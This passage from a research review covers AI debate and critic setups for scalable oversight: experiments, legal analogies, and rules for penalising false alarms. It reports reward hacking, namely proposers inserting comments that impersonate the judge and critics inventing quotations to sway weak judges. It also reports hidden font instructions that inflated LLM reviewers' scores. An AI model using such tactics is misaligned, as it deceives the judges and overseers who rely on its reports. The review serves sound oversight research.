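### A critic that may agree

Elasky and colleagues used one model as both proposer and critic, and a weaker model as judge. The proposer wrote its own answer and the critic decided whether to agree with it, so neither was forced to argue an assigned side. In the comparison condition, open consultancy, the proposer defended its answer without a critic.

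The study used 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark in which the solver infers a rule from a few example grids and applies it to a new one. The judge saw each problem and answer in full. A program counted as correct if it passed hidden tests, and a puzzle answer counted as correct if it exactly matched the target grid.

They scored the judges by macro-F1, because plain accuracy flatters a judge who always gives the same verdict. For each verdict, "right" and "wrong", let *P* be the share of those verdicts that are true and *R* the share of such answers that receive that verdict. Then

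F1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*),

and macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores. If 74 of 100 answers are right, a judge who endorses everything is 74% accurate. Its F1 is 0.85 for "right" and 0 for "wrong", so its macro-F1 is only 0.43. One point below means 0.01.

| Task | Debater and judge | Share solved alone | Gain from debate over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% and 65.2% | 14.0 points (7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
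| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% and 12.5% | 14.0 points |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | 60.5% and 28.8% | 15.7 points |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% and 59.0% | 1.4 points (not significant) |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 65.2% and 52.0% | −0.2 points (not significant) |

The last two results do not rule out a small benefit, because the experiment could reliably detect only gains above roughly three to five points.

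Where debate helped, it mainly stopped judges from endorsing wrong answers. These endorsements fell from 16.0% to 8.7% of all verdicts with the larger Qwen pairing, from 18.3% to 8.3% with Gemini, and from 27.7% to 18.5% with Opus. Rejections of right answers stayed below 4% of verdicts. Because most answers were right, the drop is larger when measured as a share of wrong answers only. The Opus judge endorsed about 70% of wrong answers after consultancy and about 47% after debate.

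### The critics' own mistakes

Dividing the critics' errors by the number of right and wrong answers gives their rates of misses and false alarms:

| Critic | Wrong answers it agreed with (misses) | Right answers it objected to (false alarms) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 27% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 22% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51% | 3% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 53% | 4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 37% | 16% |

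Every critic's more common error was agreeing with a wrong answer, not raising a false alarm about a right one. Critics raised almost no false alarms on the puzzles, where Gemini raised one across 75 right answers. Programming gave them more opportunity to do so. Elasky and colleagues suggest this is because a critic that invents a rule for a puzzle has to make it fit several worked examples, whereas a false account of what a program does can look convincing to a judge who isn't running the program.

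The critics' stances were also informative because they were free to agree. About 26% of the larger Qwen model's programs were wrong. The chance that a program was wrong was 85% if the critic objected and 9% if it agreed. If the critic had been required to object, its objection alone would have left the chance at 26%.

A critic that is free to agree with an answer can reassure a judge in a way that one limited to objecting cannot. When Opus 4.5 judged answers without a critic, it rejected about a third of the right ones, apparently because it could seldom solve the puzzles itself. After it saw the critic's opening statement, its acceptance rate rose by 33 percentage points for right answers and 9 for wrong ones.

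Letting critics choose their stance also has a drawback. When the critics agreed with wrong answers, they had nearly always adopted the proposer's framing of the problem and checked the answer against it. A critic assigned to attack might have searched harder and found some of the flaws they missed. No critic in this study had to attack, and critics stood to lose by objecting to a sound solution. The low false-alarm rates are therefore good evidence that critics need not exaggerate, but they don't measure how much the same models would have exaggerated if assigned a side.

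### When the critic's opinion helps

Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions that held in the three pairings that gained from debate and failed in the other two.

One requirement is that the critic be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Using a stronger model as the critic did not guarantee this. The gpt-oss critic did slightly worse than the gpt-oss judge did alone, and the smaller Qwen critic did only 0.7 points better than its judge. Being better at checking answers than at producing them was not enough either, since that was true in all five pairings.

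The other condition is that the judge checks what the critic alleges. Claude Opus read samples of the transcripts and recorded whether judges who reached the right verdict had checked anything themselves. In the three pairings that gained, they had in at least 91% of debates. The gpt-oss judge checked in 82% of consultancies but only 31% of debates, and in 16% when it saw just the critic's opening. The smaller Qwen judge's rates in the same three settings were 67%, 53% and 25%. Nobody reviewed these labels by hand, but a few wrong labels could not explain a fall from 82% to 16%.

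Two cases illustrate the difference. In one, a program had to build a tree with a given number of nodes and a given sum of subtree sizes. The program rejected sums that were too small, but it used the wrong minimum. Without a critic, the larger Qwen pairing's judge reran the examples from the problem statement and accepted the program. With a critic, the judge worked through the critic's argument about the minimum, built a three-node test that neither debater had tried, and found the bug.

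In the other case, the gpt-oss critic correctly pointed out that a program failed when its input was zero, but misreported what the program would print. The judge wrongly claimed that the code handled zero separately, and accepted the program with 99% confidence. A judge that doesn't check the critic's claims can believe an invented flaw as easily as this one dismissed a real flaw.

Part of debate's measured benefit over consultancy came from a poor baseline. The original prompt told judges to distrust the proposer's self-defence and to construct their own test of the answer. With the larger Qwen pairing, removing these instructions and two others raised macro-F1 under consultancy from 0.69 to 0.77, while the score under debate hardly changed. Some judges had apparently followed the sceptical instructions by inventing bugs. In one debate, the proposer and the critic correctly agreed that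 a program was sound, but the judge rejected it over an error that the preceding line of code prevented. Judges can therefore raise false alarms themselves, and a critic that agrees with the proposer offers some protection against them.

A stronger judge also benefited less from the critic. When the 122B model judged debates between copies of itself, debate's lead over consultancy shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3, and with the simpler prompt it was no longer significant. In a June update that adds mathematics problems, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes the condition as a capability threshold that the judge must reach. Together, these results suggest that debate helps judges that can check an objection but would not have thought of it themselves. However, the pairings that gained also used the most capable models, and with so few pairings it is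 hard to separate the two explanations.

### What rebuttals added

In the same study, having the proposer and critic rebut each other after stating their positions made no measurable difference to the judges' macro-F1. In the three pairings that gained from debate, the verdict was the same with and without rebuttals 94% to 99% of the time. In the smaller Qwen pairing's debates, rebuttals turned 104 rejections into endorsements and 28 endorsements into rejections, with no net benefit.

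One reason may be that neither participant could change position after the opening. Once a critic chose to object, it was in much the same position as one with an assigned side. In one programming debate, a critic traced a correct program but left out a step that updated a counter, and concluded that the output was wrong. When the proposer pointed out the missing step, the critic repeated the faulty trace. In a puzzle debate, a critic misread a 6 in the proposer's grid as a 7 and stood by the misreading even after the proposer quoted the row again. These are single cases, but they suggest that a critic should be able to withdraw an objection as well as decline to make one.

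One-sided advocacy did change verdicts on the puzzles. Judges who heard the proposer defend its answer were much less likely to reject right answers but more likely to endorse wrong ones. With Opus, wrongful rejections fell from 21.0% of verdicts to 2.5%, while wrongful endorsements rose from 16.0% to 27.7%. A second independent adviser was no substitute for a critic. On programming problems, the second adviser made no clear difference to the larger Qwen pairing's score and lowered the smaller pairing's score by 5.6 points.

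### Letting the debaters change their minds

If part of the problem is that debaters hold their positions regardless of the evidence, they might do better by trying to settle their disagreement. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, using 620 difficult multiple-choice questions, mostly scientific, on which two models had disagreed and one was right. The two models were either GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 or GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking. The judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, were far weaker.

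In the debate condition, each model defended its own first answer for five turns and could not change it. In the cooperative condition, the models began each turn by identifying the crux, the premise or step on which their disagreement rested. Each then kept its answer or adopted the other's. In another condition, double consultancy, the judge read five turns of argument from each model, but neither model saw the other's arguments.

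| Condition | Judges' average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Double consultancy | 57.0% |
| Cooperative resolution | 62.1% |

Cooperation beat debate in ten of the twelve combinations of models, judge and question set, and the difference was statistically clear in eight. The improvement is real, but the judges contributed little to it. The two models reached agreement on at least 96% of questions, and GPT-4o-mini endorsed the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases, so the method works about as well as the models' own discussion. The stronger model of each pair was right 64.6% of the time on its own, so a judge who knew which model to trust could have done slightly better by accepting its answer without any discussion.

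The discussion's 62% accuracy also implies that the two models agreed on a wrong answer for more than a third of the questions, and on those the judge heard no dissent. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models follow instructions and reason honestly, and acknowledge that a dishonest model could defeat either method. Their results therefore do not show that cooperation would survive training in which one model gains from misleading the judge.

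The comparison between debate and double consultancy is more informative about partisan argument, because each model defended its own first answer in both conditions and the main difference was that models in debate could attack each other. Judges were on average eight points less accurate after debate than after double consultancy. Most of the drop came from questions in Humanity's Last Exam, the hardest of the three sets, where judges averaged 38% after debate and 55% after double consultancy. On SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, they averaged 52% and 59%. On the GPQA science questions, GPT-4o-mini did slightly better after debate.

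Inflated criticism is one possible explanation. If the attacks were equally forceful whether or not the target was right, a weak judge would have found it harder to recognise the better argument. But Jiang and colleagues suggest that long exchanges are hard to follow. They did not count unfounded allegations in the transcripts. Cooperative resolution, in which participants had no side to defend, also did worse than double consultancy with the GPT-4o and Claude pairing (56.5% to 59.3%), which favours their explanation.

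### Human judges and AI judges

Carro and colleagues went back to assigning sides, but used human judges as well as AI ones. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. In debate, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for one of the statements, writing simultaneously for three turns of up to 100 words each. In consultancy, a single copy argued for one of the statements. Before and after the exchange, the 507 human participants, split across five conditions, said which statement they believed.

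Debate raised participants' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while accuracy in the consultancy group stayed about the same, at 51.3% before and 48.8% after. The debate group improved significantly, but it started lower and finished about nine points above the consultancy group. The percentages are consistent with groups of only 92 and 80 people, and a nine-point gap between groups that small could easily be chance. The evidence that debate improved accuracy is therefore stronger than the evidence that it made people more accurate than consultancy would have.

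The AI judges that had received no special instructions mostly knew the subject already:

| AI judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only GPT-5.2's improvement and Gemma-3-4B's decline were statistically significant. Claude Sonnet 4 also lost about eight points after consultancy. In all these debates, one side attacked a true statement that most judges initially believed, and for the weakest models the attack seems to have succeeded more often than the defence.

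Carro and colleagues also planted true or false beliefs in some judges' instructions. In Thibaut and Walker's courtroom experiments, hearing two opposing presenters had made people rely less on their prior expectations. Debate instead reinforced Claude Sonnet 4's planted beliefs, lowering its accuracy from 13% to 8% when the belief was false and raising it slightly when the belief was true. Consultancy weakened both kinds of belief. Other models behaved differently. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 4% to 20% after it started with false beliefs. The instructions also asked judges to answer from the planted point of view, so judges that kept their planted beliefs may partly have been following instructions.

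Pooling several people's verdicts helped more than adding discussion. When human judges' votes were weighted by confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people deliberate afterwards did not improve it further. In panels of copies of one AI model, judges in the minority gave up a correct view more often than they corrected a mistaken one.

### Task, judge or assigned side

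The measured gains are hard to compare directly because each experiment used a different baseline. Elasky and colleagues compared debate with an adviser that defends its own answer, Jiang and colleagues compared it with two advisers, and Carro and colleagues compared it with what judges believed beforehand.

The task explains part of the disagreement. Debate was most successful in the reading experiments, where the judge lacked the story and a debater could quote from it. Carro and colleagues think their AI judges gained so little because the relevant facts were probably already in the models' training data. A debate could only confirm the right answer such a judge already had or persuade it to switch to a wrong one.

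The judge's ability also matters, but the relationship isn't linear. With the GPT-4o and Claude pairing, cooperation beat debate by 6.3 points for the weakest judges and lost by about three points for stronger ones, evidently because stronger judges could use the argument. In Elasky and colleagues' two failures, the judges stopped checking once a critic had spoken. The human participants' results are hard to reconcile with a simple ability threshold, because they benefited despite knowing little about the subjects and being far less capable than the debaters by most benchmarks. People may be better than small models at spotting an evasive reply, but none of the experiments tested this.

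Assigned sides alone do not explain the pattern. Debate between assigned sides helped in the reading experiments and with Carro and colleagues' human judges, while critics who chose their stance failed to help in two of Elasky and colleagues' five pairings. These results do not show that assigned sides are harmless, because every experiment that changed how participants got their positions also changed the task, the judge or the baseline.

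An effect of speaking order could also be mistaken for an effect of the critic's side. Carro and colleagues had their debaters write simultaneously because their earlier work suggested that judges favour whoever speaks second. If the critic always speaks last, some of its success against sound answers may come from that position.

### Critics that gain only from rejection

The critic in Kenton and colleagues' training game comes closest to an assigned attacker, since it is rewarded only for votes against the solution. On balance the critic helped the proposer, which at its peak solved 74.7% of new mathematics problems, compared with 72.6% when it trained without a critic and 77.3% when the reward came from the true answers. The judge's ability to tell right solutions from wrong ones also held up, whereas without a critic it declined steadily as the proposer learned tricks such as inserting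 comments that impersonated the judge. By 60% of the way through training without a critic, almost every solution contained such comments.

The critic nevertheless learned to exaggerate. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was correct, but later it rarely did. Some of its objections identified steps that the proposer really had skipped. Others were quibbles about the wording of the problem, such as whether the numbers had to be real or could be complex. The quibbles occasionally won some of the judge's eight votes but seldom a majority, so a user would usually have received the right verdict. They could still distort the training, because a correct solution that loses two votes receives a reward of 0.75 instead of 1, even though the judge accepts it.

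The exaggeration did more damage when the judge was weaker. When the researchers stopped the judge from reasoning before it answered and limited its replies to fewer than fifty words, the critic came to rely on bluffs. It invented quotations and falsely accused the proposer of misreading the problem, and these bluffs easily swayed the judge. Kenton and colleagues describe a similar result from a concurrent experiment by Wells and others, in which the proposer became more accurate but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious critiques.

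Letting the proposer rebut the critic recovered much of the accuracy lost by training with the weakened judge, bringing the proposer close to the accuracy it reached with the normal judge and no rebuttal. Rebuttals did not help under the normal judge. This may explain why they added nothing in Elasky and colleagues' debates, where most critics seldom raised a false alarm that needed an answer. Rebuttals seem useful when the critic gains from attacking and the judge cannot recognize a misleading attack without help. However, the proposer also began using capital letters and accusations when it could reply.

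### The experiment that is missing

An experiment could directly measure the effect of a critic's side by giving one model the same answers under three separate instructions (attack them, defend them or assess them neutrally) and recording its allegations and a judge's verdicts. A search found no such experiment. Dietrich's study used critical, charitable and neutral readers but did not check whether their allegations were true.

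The closest available evidence is a comparison of two prompts in Kenton and colleagues' game. Under one prompt, the critic was an "Honest Broker" whose main duty was to the truth and who was supposed to confirm correct solutions. Under the other, it was supposed to give the strongest evidence against the solution. If it found no error, it was not to admit this but to direct the judge to the part that most needed checking. After training, critics with either prompt behaved the same way, including raising quibbles, because the reward had overridden the instruction.

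This result is informative about rewards but weak evidence of the size of the effect. Both critics had the same reward, so neither was a neutral baseline, and the comparison is based on a description of their tactics instead of a count of their false alarms.

An inability to recognise correct solutions probably doesn't explain all the critic's late-stage objections. In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues rewarded the critic for classifying solutions correctly, and it learned to do so reasonably well, so the same model could evidently have recognised many of the correct ones. When they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the true verdict, whether by attacking or supporting the solution, it improved only slowly. They suspect that the judge's votes were too noisy to learn from, or that the judge was too hard to persuade.

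## How to set the rules for critics

The trained critic in Kenton and colleagues' game exaggerated because false alarms carried almost no penalty. An obvious remedy is to penalize them more. The penalty needs to be large enough to stop the exaggeration but small enough that the critic still reports real flaws.

### A penalty for false alarms

Under the earlier penalty rule, a critic that earns 1 point for a real flaw and loses *L* points for a false alarm gains by objecting only when *p*, its estimate of the chance that the flaw is real, satisfies

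*p* > *L*/(1 + *L*).

The right value of *L* depends on how much errors harm the overseers, the people who rely on the critic. Suppose a miss does them harm *M* and a false alarm does them harm *A*. Their expected harm is *pM* if the critic stays silent and (1 − *p*)*A* if it objects, so they want an objection when *p* > *A*/(*A* + *M*). The critic's threshold matches theirs if *L* = *A*/*M*.

If a crash in the merge program would take 20 hours to fix and a false alarm wastes one hour, *L* is 0.05, and the critic should speak up when it is at least 5% sure. If the flaw is a confusing variable name that would waste half an hour, *L* is 2, and the critic should be at least 67% sure.

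So far somebody has recognised every false alarm. Now suppose that the judge recognises one only with probability *q*, and otherwise rewards it like a real flaw. The penalty has to rise to some higher value, *L*′, to keep the critic's threshold in the same place. At that threshold the odds that the flaw is real are *L* to 1, so for each false alarm the critic expects *L* points from real flaws. It also expects 1 − *q* points from false alarms that get through, and it loses *qL*′ on the ones that don't. These balance when

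*L*′ = (*L* + 1 − *q*)/*q*.

If *L* is 1 and the judge recognises half of all false alarms, the penalty must be 3. With the original penalty of 1, the critic would win a point for a false alarm as often as it lost one, and it would gain by objecting to everything.

These figures are illustrative, and the formula is a poor guide when the judge is weak. A judge who recognises one false alarm in ten would need a penalty of 19. If this judge also wrongly dismisses one real flaw in ten, a critic that is certain of a flaw expects a score of 0.9 − 0.1 × 19 = −1, so it never objects. The value of *q* can also change, because a critic that trains against one judge can learn which false alarms that judge misses. The critic facing Kenton and colleagues' weakened judge did this with invented quotations.

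It is safer to score the critic only on objections that a reliable check has settled. Suppose the developer picks a tenth of the critic's objections at random, runs the program on the input that supposedly breaks it, and gives the rest a score of zero. The critic's average reward is then a tenth of *p* − (1 − *p*)*L*, which is positive for the same values of *p* as before, so the penalty can stay at *L*. However, the critic has a tenth of the incentive to search and learns from far fewer examples.

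Even a well-enforced penalty for false allegations does little to prevent sincere error, because taking a side may already have raised the critic's own estimate of *p*. It does nothing to prevent slanted truth, which contains no false allegations.

Rules can also limit what counts as a flaw. Elasky and colleagues told the critic not to complain about a program's speed or memory use and to accept any reasonable reading of an ambiguous problem. This removes many quibbles that a penalty would otherwise have to deter one at a time. The same instructions let the proposer and critic both win when the critic agrees with a correct solution, which gives the critic a reason to stay silent about sound work. But if the reward depends on what the judge believes, they can also both win by agreeing on a wrong answer that the judge will accept. Irving and colleagues let only one debater win because of this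 danger.

### Choosing between false alarms and misses

OpenAI faced the choice of threshold when it trained a code reviewer for its programming system, Codex. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, report that they deliberately gave up some recall for precision. Their reason was that developers stop using a tool that wastes their time, and a reviewer that nobody reads catches nothing. They wanted each comment to have a positive expected value, which they wrote as

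*P*(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − *P*(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

If *S* is the cost saved, *V* the cost of checking and *A* the further damage from a false alarm, a comment is worth making when

*p* > (*V* + *A*)/(*S* + *A*).

When *V* is zero, this is the same as the overseers' rule above. Checking raises the threshold because somebody has to do it even when the comment is right. If *V* and *A* are both one hour, the reviewer should be at least 67% sure of a bug that would waste two hours before raising it, but only 2% sure of one that would waste a hundred. If checking a comment would take longer than the time the flaw would waste, the reviewer shouldn't raise it, even if certain. Trębacz and colleagues give the example of a typo in a comment in somebody's personal research notebook.

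Checking a comment can take considerable time. In a talk with the same title, Trębacz described several occasions when a comment looked wrong and it took an hour's investigation to establish that the reviewer was right. Experienced engineers whom OpenAI hired to assess the comments also struggled with code they had not written. A hurried developer's dismissal of a comment is therefore an unreliable basis for penalising the critic.

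By October 2025 the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 proposed code changes a day from outside OpenAI. It commented on 36% of the changes written entirely by Codex. Authors altered their code in response to 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on changes written by people. Within OpenAI, authors altered their code in response to 52.7% of comments, and more than 80% of reactions to comments were positive.

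These are good signs that developers found the comments useful, but they don't measure precision, because a developer may ignore a real bug or make a harmless edit to satisfy the reviewer. They don't measure recall either, since developers can't react to comments the reviewer never made. Trębacz and colleagues tested recall on bugs that people had already confirmed, and acknowledge that this cannot assess anything new the reviewer might find.

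Instructions could make the reviewer report only the most certain and critical problems, everything it found, or something in between. Changing them traded precision against recall, as a change in threshold should. Giving the model the whole codebase and letting it run programs improved both, so it made the critic more capable. A developer who can give the critic this access should do so before debating the threshold.

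For automatic checks during training, Trębacz and colleagues prefer the opposite balance, accepting more false alarms to catch as many mistakes as possible. No developer has to read these false alarms, and the checker can have extra information about the task. This is reasonable up to a point, but the model that writes the code learns from the false alarms, and the researchers warn that it may become overcautious or adopt a stilted style to get past an oversensitive checker.

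High-stakes oversight should usually favour recall too. In the earlier example of two critics, lowering the reporting threshold from 0.75 to 0 caught 32 more flawed answers per thousand and raised 219 more false alarms. That is worthwhile if a miss does more than about seven times as much harm as a false alarm. Missing a flaw that lets an attacker into a hospital's records easily meets that condition, but missing a report's bad formatting does not. The ratio also depends on how common flaws are. If only 1% of answers were flawed instead of 20%, a miss would have to do about 170 times as much harm as a false alarm.

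How overseers use the critic's silence also matters. If silence lets a system take an irreversible action, such as deleting a database, it needs to be strong evidence of safety, and only a critic with a low threshold for objecting can provide that. OpenAI's reviewer is unsuited to this purpose. Trębacz and colleagues worry that teams will treat a clean review as a guarantee.

A low threshold also requires enough capacity to check what the critic reports. If there are more false alarms than the people or programs doing the checking can handle, real flaws will get lost among them, and a threshold meant to reduce misses will increase them. The critic can be very sensitive when a quick automatic test can settle most objections, as it can for an alleged crash, but not when every objection needs an hour of an expert's time.

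### Experts who testify together

Adversarial procedure counters a biased expert with an opposing expert, but this may not help much. *Expert Evidence*, a summary of studies from the psychologist Margaret Kovera's laboratory, reports that cross-examination did not seem to make jurors more sensitive to flaws in research. Hearing an opposing expert made them more sceptical of expert evidence in general, but no better at telling good research from bad. In signal detection terms, the opposing expert seems to have lowered jurors' threshold for doubt without changing their sensitivity.

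One alternative is to have the two experts testify together, which lawyers call concurrent evidence or "hot-tubbing". The experts first write a joint statement of what they agree and disagree about. At the trial, they take the oath together, and the judge leads a discussion of each disagreement in turn. The experts may question each other, and the lawyers ask their questions last.

People who have used the procedure mostly like it. In surveys for the Civil Justice Council's *Concurrent Expert Evidence and 'Hot-Tubbing' in English Litigation Since the 'Jackson Reforms'* (2016), 83% of judges who had used it said it improved the quality of the evidence, and all of them said it helped them decide disputed points. But the experts were divided on whether it made experts more neutral, with 44% saying yes and 42% saying no.

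An experiment in *Testing the Waters* (Perillo, Perillo and colleagues, 2021) gives more reason for doubt. Clinicians and advanced doctoral students assessed whether a defendant was criminally responsible. Some prepared to testify in the usual adversarial way, others wrote a joint report and testified together, and a third group worked for the court. Prosecution experts rated the defendant far more responsible than defence experts did (*d* = 1.87). The gap did not shrink with joint testimony, or as the experts went from reading the evidence to writing reports and testifying.

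Perillo and colleagues put participants on the side that their existing attitudes favoured, so that gap combines a selection effect with any allegiance effect. Only 48 of the 93 participants remained at the testimony stage, too few to rule out a moderate benefit. Still, an expert who already leans one way when joining a case seems unlikely to lose that leaning by discussing the case with an opponent.

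Joint testimony could help a judge even if neither expert changes their mind, because it puts their answers to each question side by side. In the nearest AI counterpart, the proposer and critic write a joint statement, and the judge then questions both about what they still dispute. Jiang and colleagues' cooperative models similarly looked for the crux of their disagreement.

A discussion led by the judge has several drawbacks. The judge has to know the subject well enough to lead the questioning, and a weaker judge may not. The Civil Justice Council also warns of apparent agreements that would not survive cross-examination, and one expert described the contest as "who dominates wins". Two AI systems can likewise agree on something false. A critic that expects to negotiate may also search less hard. A developer can limit this problem by making the critic finish its search and record its allegations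 before the discussion begins.

### Experts who do not know who hired them

In *Blind Expertise*, Robertson (2010) proposed borrowing blinding from medical trials. A party to a lawsuit that wants an expert opinion goes to an intermediary, who chooses a qualified expert and passes on the case file without revealing which side is asking. According to the Civil Jury Project's *Blinded Experts*, the expert writes the opinion before learning who the client is, so the lawyer cannot influence it. The party can then use the opinion or, if it is unfavourable, keep it secret and hire an ordinary expert instead.

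This arrangement addresses both the allegiance effect and the selection effect, as long as parties cannot keep asking until they get the answer they want. To prevent this, Robertson's *The Problem of Biased Experts, and Blinding as a Solution* requires a party that uses one blinded opinion to disclose every other one it obtained on the same question.

AI critics need that safeguard more than courts do, because it is so easy to get another opinion from an AI. Suppose a neutral critic raises a false alarm about a sound program 5% of the time. If a system drafts fifty critiques and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one alleges a flaw is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. A judge who sees only that critique will think a neutral critic found a problem, when seeing all fifty would show that nearly every one found nothing.

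Robertson also argues that a court can do better when each side consults a blinded expert than when the court appoints one expert itself. If experts are wrong 5% of the time, a single court-appointed expert misleads the court in 5% of cases. With two blinded experts, the court hears only the wrong opinion if both are wrong, which happens in 0.25% of cases if their errors are independent. In another 4.75%, each side gets a favourable opinion, so the court at least knows that the experts disagree. Two copies of one AI model would offer much less protection because they tend to make the same mistakes.

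The best-known evidence for blinded experts is about how persuasive they are. Robertson and Yokum (2012), in *The Effect of Blinded Experts on Juror Verdicts*, showed 275 mock jurors a video of a staged malpractice trial with a medical expert on each side, one of whom was blinded in some versions. Jurors found blinded experts more credible, and a blinded expert for either side roughly doubled the odds of a verdict in that side's favour. When neither expert was blinded, 46% of jurors found the doctor negligent. Doubling the odds in the patient's favour would raise this to about 63%, and doubling them in the doctor's favour would lower it to about 30%.

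Robertson and Yokum wrote the case so that the care was negligent. A blinded expert for the defence therefore moved jurors away from the intended verdict as effectively as one for the patient moved them towards it. In real cases, blinded experts might mostly testify for the side that is right, but that depends on whether blinding makes experts more accurate, which this experiment did not test. Blinding also doesn't always help both sides equally. In a criminal case described in *Mock Juror and Jury Assessment of Blinded Expert Witnesses*, a blinded expert made acquittal more likely when testifying for the defence but had no similar effect for the prosecution.

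Wong, Aharoni and colleagues (2015), in *The Potential of Blind Collaborative Justice*, did test accuracy. They asked 580 members of scientific societies for the probability that a defendant had used a certain stairwell. About 10% of the people in the building had used it. The defendant had been flagged by software that detected 99% of those who had used the stairwell but also wrongly flagged 11% of those who hadn't. The correct answer is 50%, because the software would correctly flag 9.9% of the people in the building and wrongly flag another 9.9%. Some participants believed they were working for the prosecution, some for the defence, and the rest did not know which side they were working for.

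Blinding gave no detectable advantage. Before receiving any help, the defence's experts were wrong by 32.6 percentage points on average, the blinded experts by 33.6 and the prosecution's by 34.8. However, this was a hard test for blinding. Some 88% of these participants got the answer wrong, apparently mostly because they couldn't do the calculation, and hiding the client's identity doesn't help with that. Wong and colleagues also measured only how far each answer was from 50%, so an expert who leaned towards the prosecution would have scored the same as one who leaned equally far towards the defence.

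Similar blinding is easy to arrange for an AI critic. A program can give the answer to a fresh copy of the critic without revealing whether anybody wants it accepted or rejected. But the blinding has to be thorough. A request to "find the problems in this code" reveals what the client hopes for. The choice of files, which the lawyer makes in Robertson's scheme, may reveal it too. Blinding the instructions will also achieve little if the critic was rewarded only for rejections during training, as Kenton and colleagues' "Honest Broker" was.

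The main drawback of blinding critics is that they lose a motive to search hard. In Lind and colleagues' experiment, partisan attorneys searched harder than attorneys without a client when the evidence was against their side. A critic facing a well-hidden flaw is in a similar position, and a blinded critic may give up too early. Developers can offset this by rewarding a blinded critic for every flaw it finds that a test confirms. They can also keep an attacker and add a blinded critic, so that the judge can compare their assessments of the same answer.

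### Experts whom the court appoints

American federal judges may appoint their own experts, but they rarely do. Cecil and Willging (1993) surveyed federal trial judges for *Court-Appointed Experts*, and 431 replied. Only 86 of them had ever appointed an expert, and just over half of those had done it once. Yet 87% of the judges who answered the question thought such experts could be helpful in some cases. Their reasons for not appointing one included respect for the adversarial system, difficulty paying the expert and realising too late that they needed one.

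Those who did appoint experts usually agreed with them. In 58 accounts of how a disputed issue was settled, the outcome was consistent with the expert's advice in 51 and inconsistent in 2. In the others, the expert gave no advice or was one source among several. In one case, a court-appointed physician examined a large group of workers who said their working conditions had harmed them. The jury followed the physician's finding on every worker, sometimes in favor of the worker and sometimes in favor of the employer.

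This agreement is reassuring only if the experts were right, which Cecil and Willging had no way of checking. A judge and a good expert would often agree anyway, and 21 of the judges volunteered that the expert's opinion had not been the only or the most important factor. Still, when a court-appointed expert makes a mistake, the court is likely to make it too. It may also be hard to find somebody neutral to appoint. The Federal Court of Australia's *Using the "Hot Tub"* recounts the English judge George Jessel's complaint in 1876 that a court first had to find an unbiased expert.

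The AI counterpart is a critic that works for the judge and can run the program and demand the proposer's logs. This suits cases where the proposer has private information, which inquisitorial referees were better at uncovering in Block and colleagues' experiments. Like a blinded critic, this critic lacks a partisan's motive to search. The arrangement also encourages the judge to defer to the critic, and some of Elasky and colleagues' judges had already stopped checking for themselves once a critic had spoken.

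An AI critic with no assigned side may still be biased. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) compared 12 models with human reviewers on papers submitted to machine-learning conferences. Most of the models rated papers too highly, with the Gemini, Qwen and Llama families well above the human scores, but GPT-5.4 and its smaller version rated them too low. Relying on a single neutral critic also means that an attacker has only one model to manipulate. Instructions hidden in a paper's fonts lifted between 65% and 76% of low-scoring papers above the acceptance threshold when the reviewer was GPT-4o-mini or a Gemini model. A proposer could try the same trick on the judge's critic to get its answer accepted, and there would be no opponent to point it out.

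### A paired-role audit

All these choices depend on how much a particular critic exaggerates when it is assigned a side. A developer can measure this by giving one model the same answers with instructions to attack them, to defend them and to assess them neutrally. This experiment is missing from the literature on debate.

Suppose the developer collects 400 programs, 200 sound and 200 with a known flaw. With an even split, both error rates are measured on the same number of programs. The labels need care, since even the programs that Farrag had audited turned out to contain defects. The programs should also cover different tasks. In the collection that Farrag re-examined, 533 pairs of programs from one benchmark covered only 91 distinct tasks, so a single wrong label could count against a critic several times.

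The three instructions should have the same length, hints and report format, and differ only in the side they assign. The developer should also write several versions of each, as Gupta and Tanwisuth did in their study of refusals, so that the result does not depend on one phrasing. Each report should come from a fresh copy of the model that has not seen the program in another role.

The attacker must be free to report that it found nothing, since compulsory objections are uninformative whatever the model. For each report, the developer should record:

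- whether the critic alleged a flaw, and how confident it was
- where it located the flaw, how serious it said the flaw was, and whether it named an input on which the program fails
- whether the allegation was true, including on flawed programs, where a critic can object for the wrong reason
- which facts in the program's favour the neutral critic mentioned and the attacker left out
- the verdict of a judge who did not know the critic's instructions, and the same judge's verdict without any critique.

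The difference between the attacker's false alarm rate and the neutral critic's is the most direct measure of inflated criticism. When both report the same real flaw, the difference in their severity grades measures exaggeration. The omitted facts give some idea of slant, which the other measures miss. Comparing the defender with the neutral critic also tests whether the two sides' biases are equal in size, as they would have to be to cancel out.

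### Telling a lower threshold from lower ability

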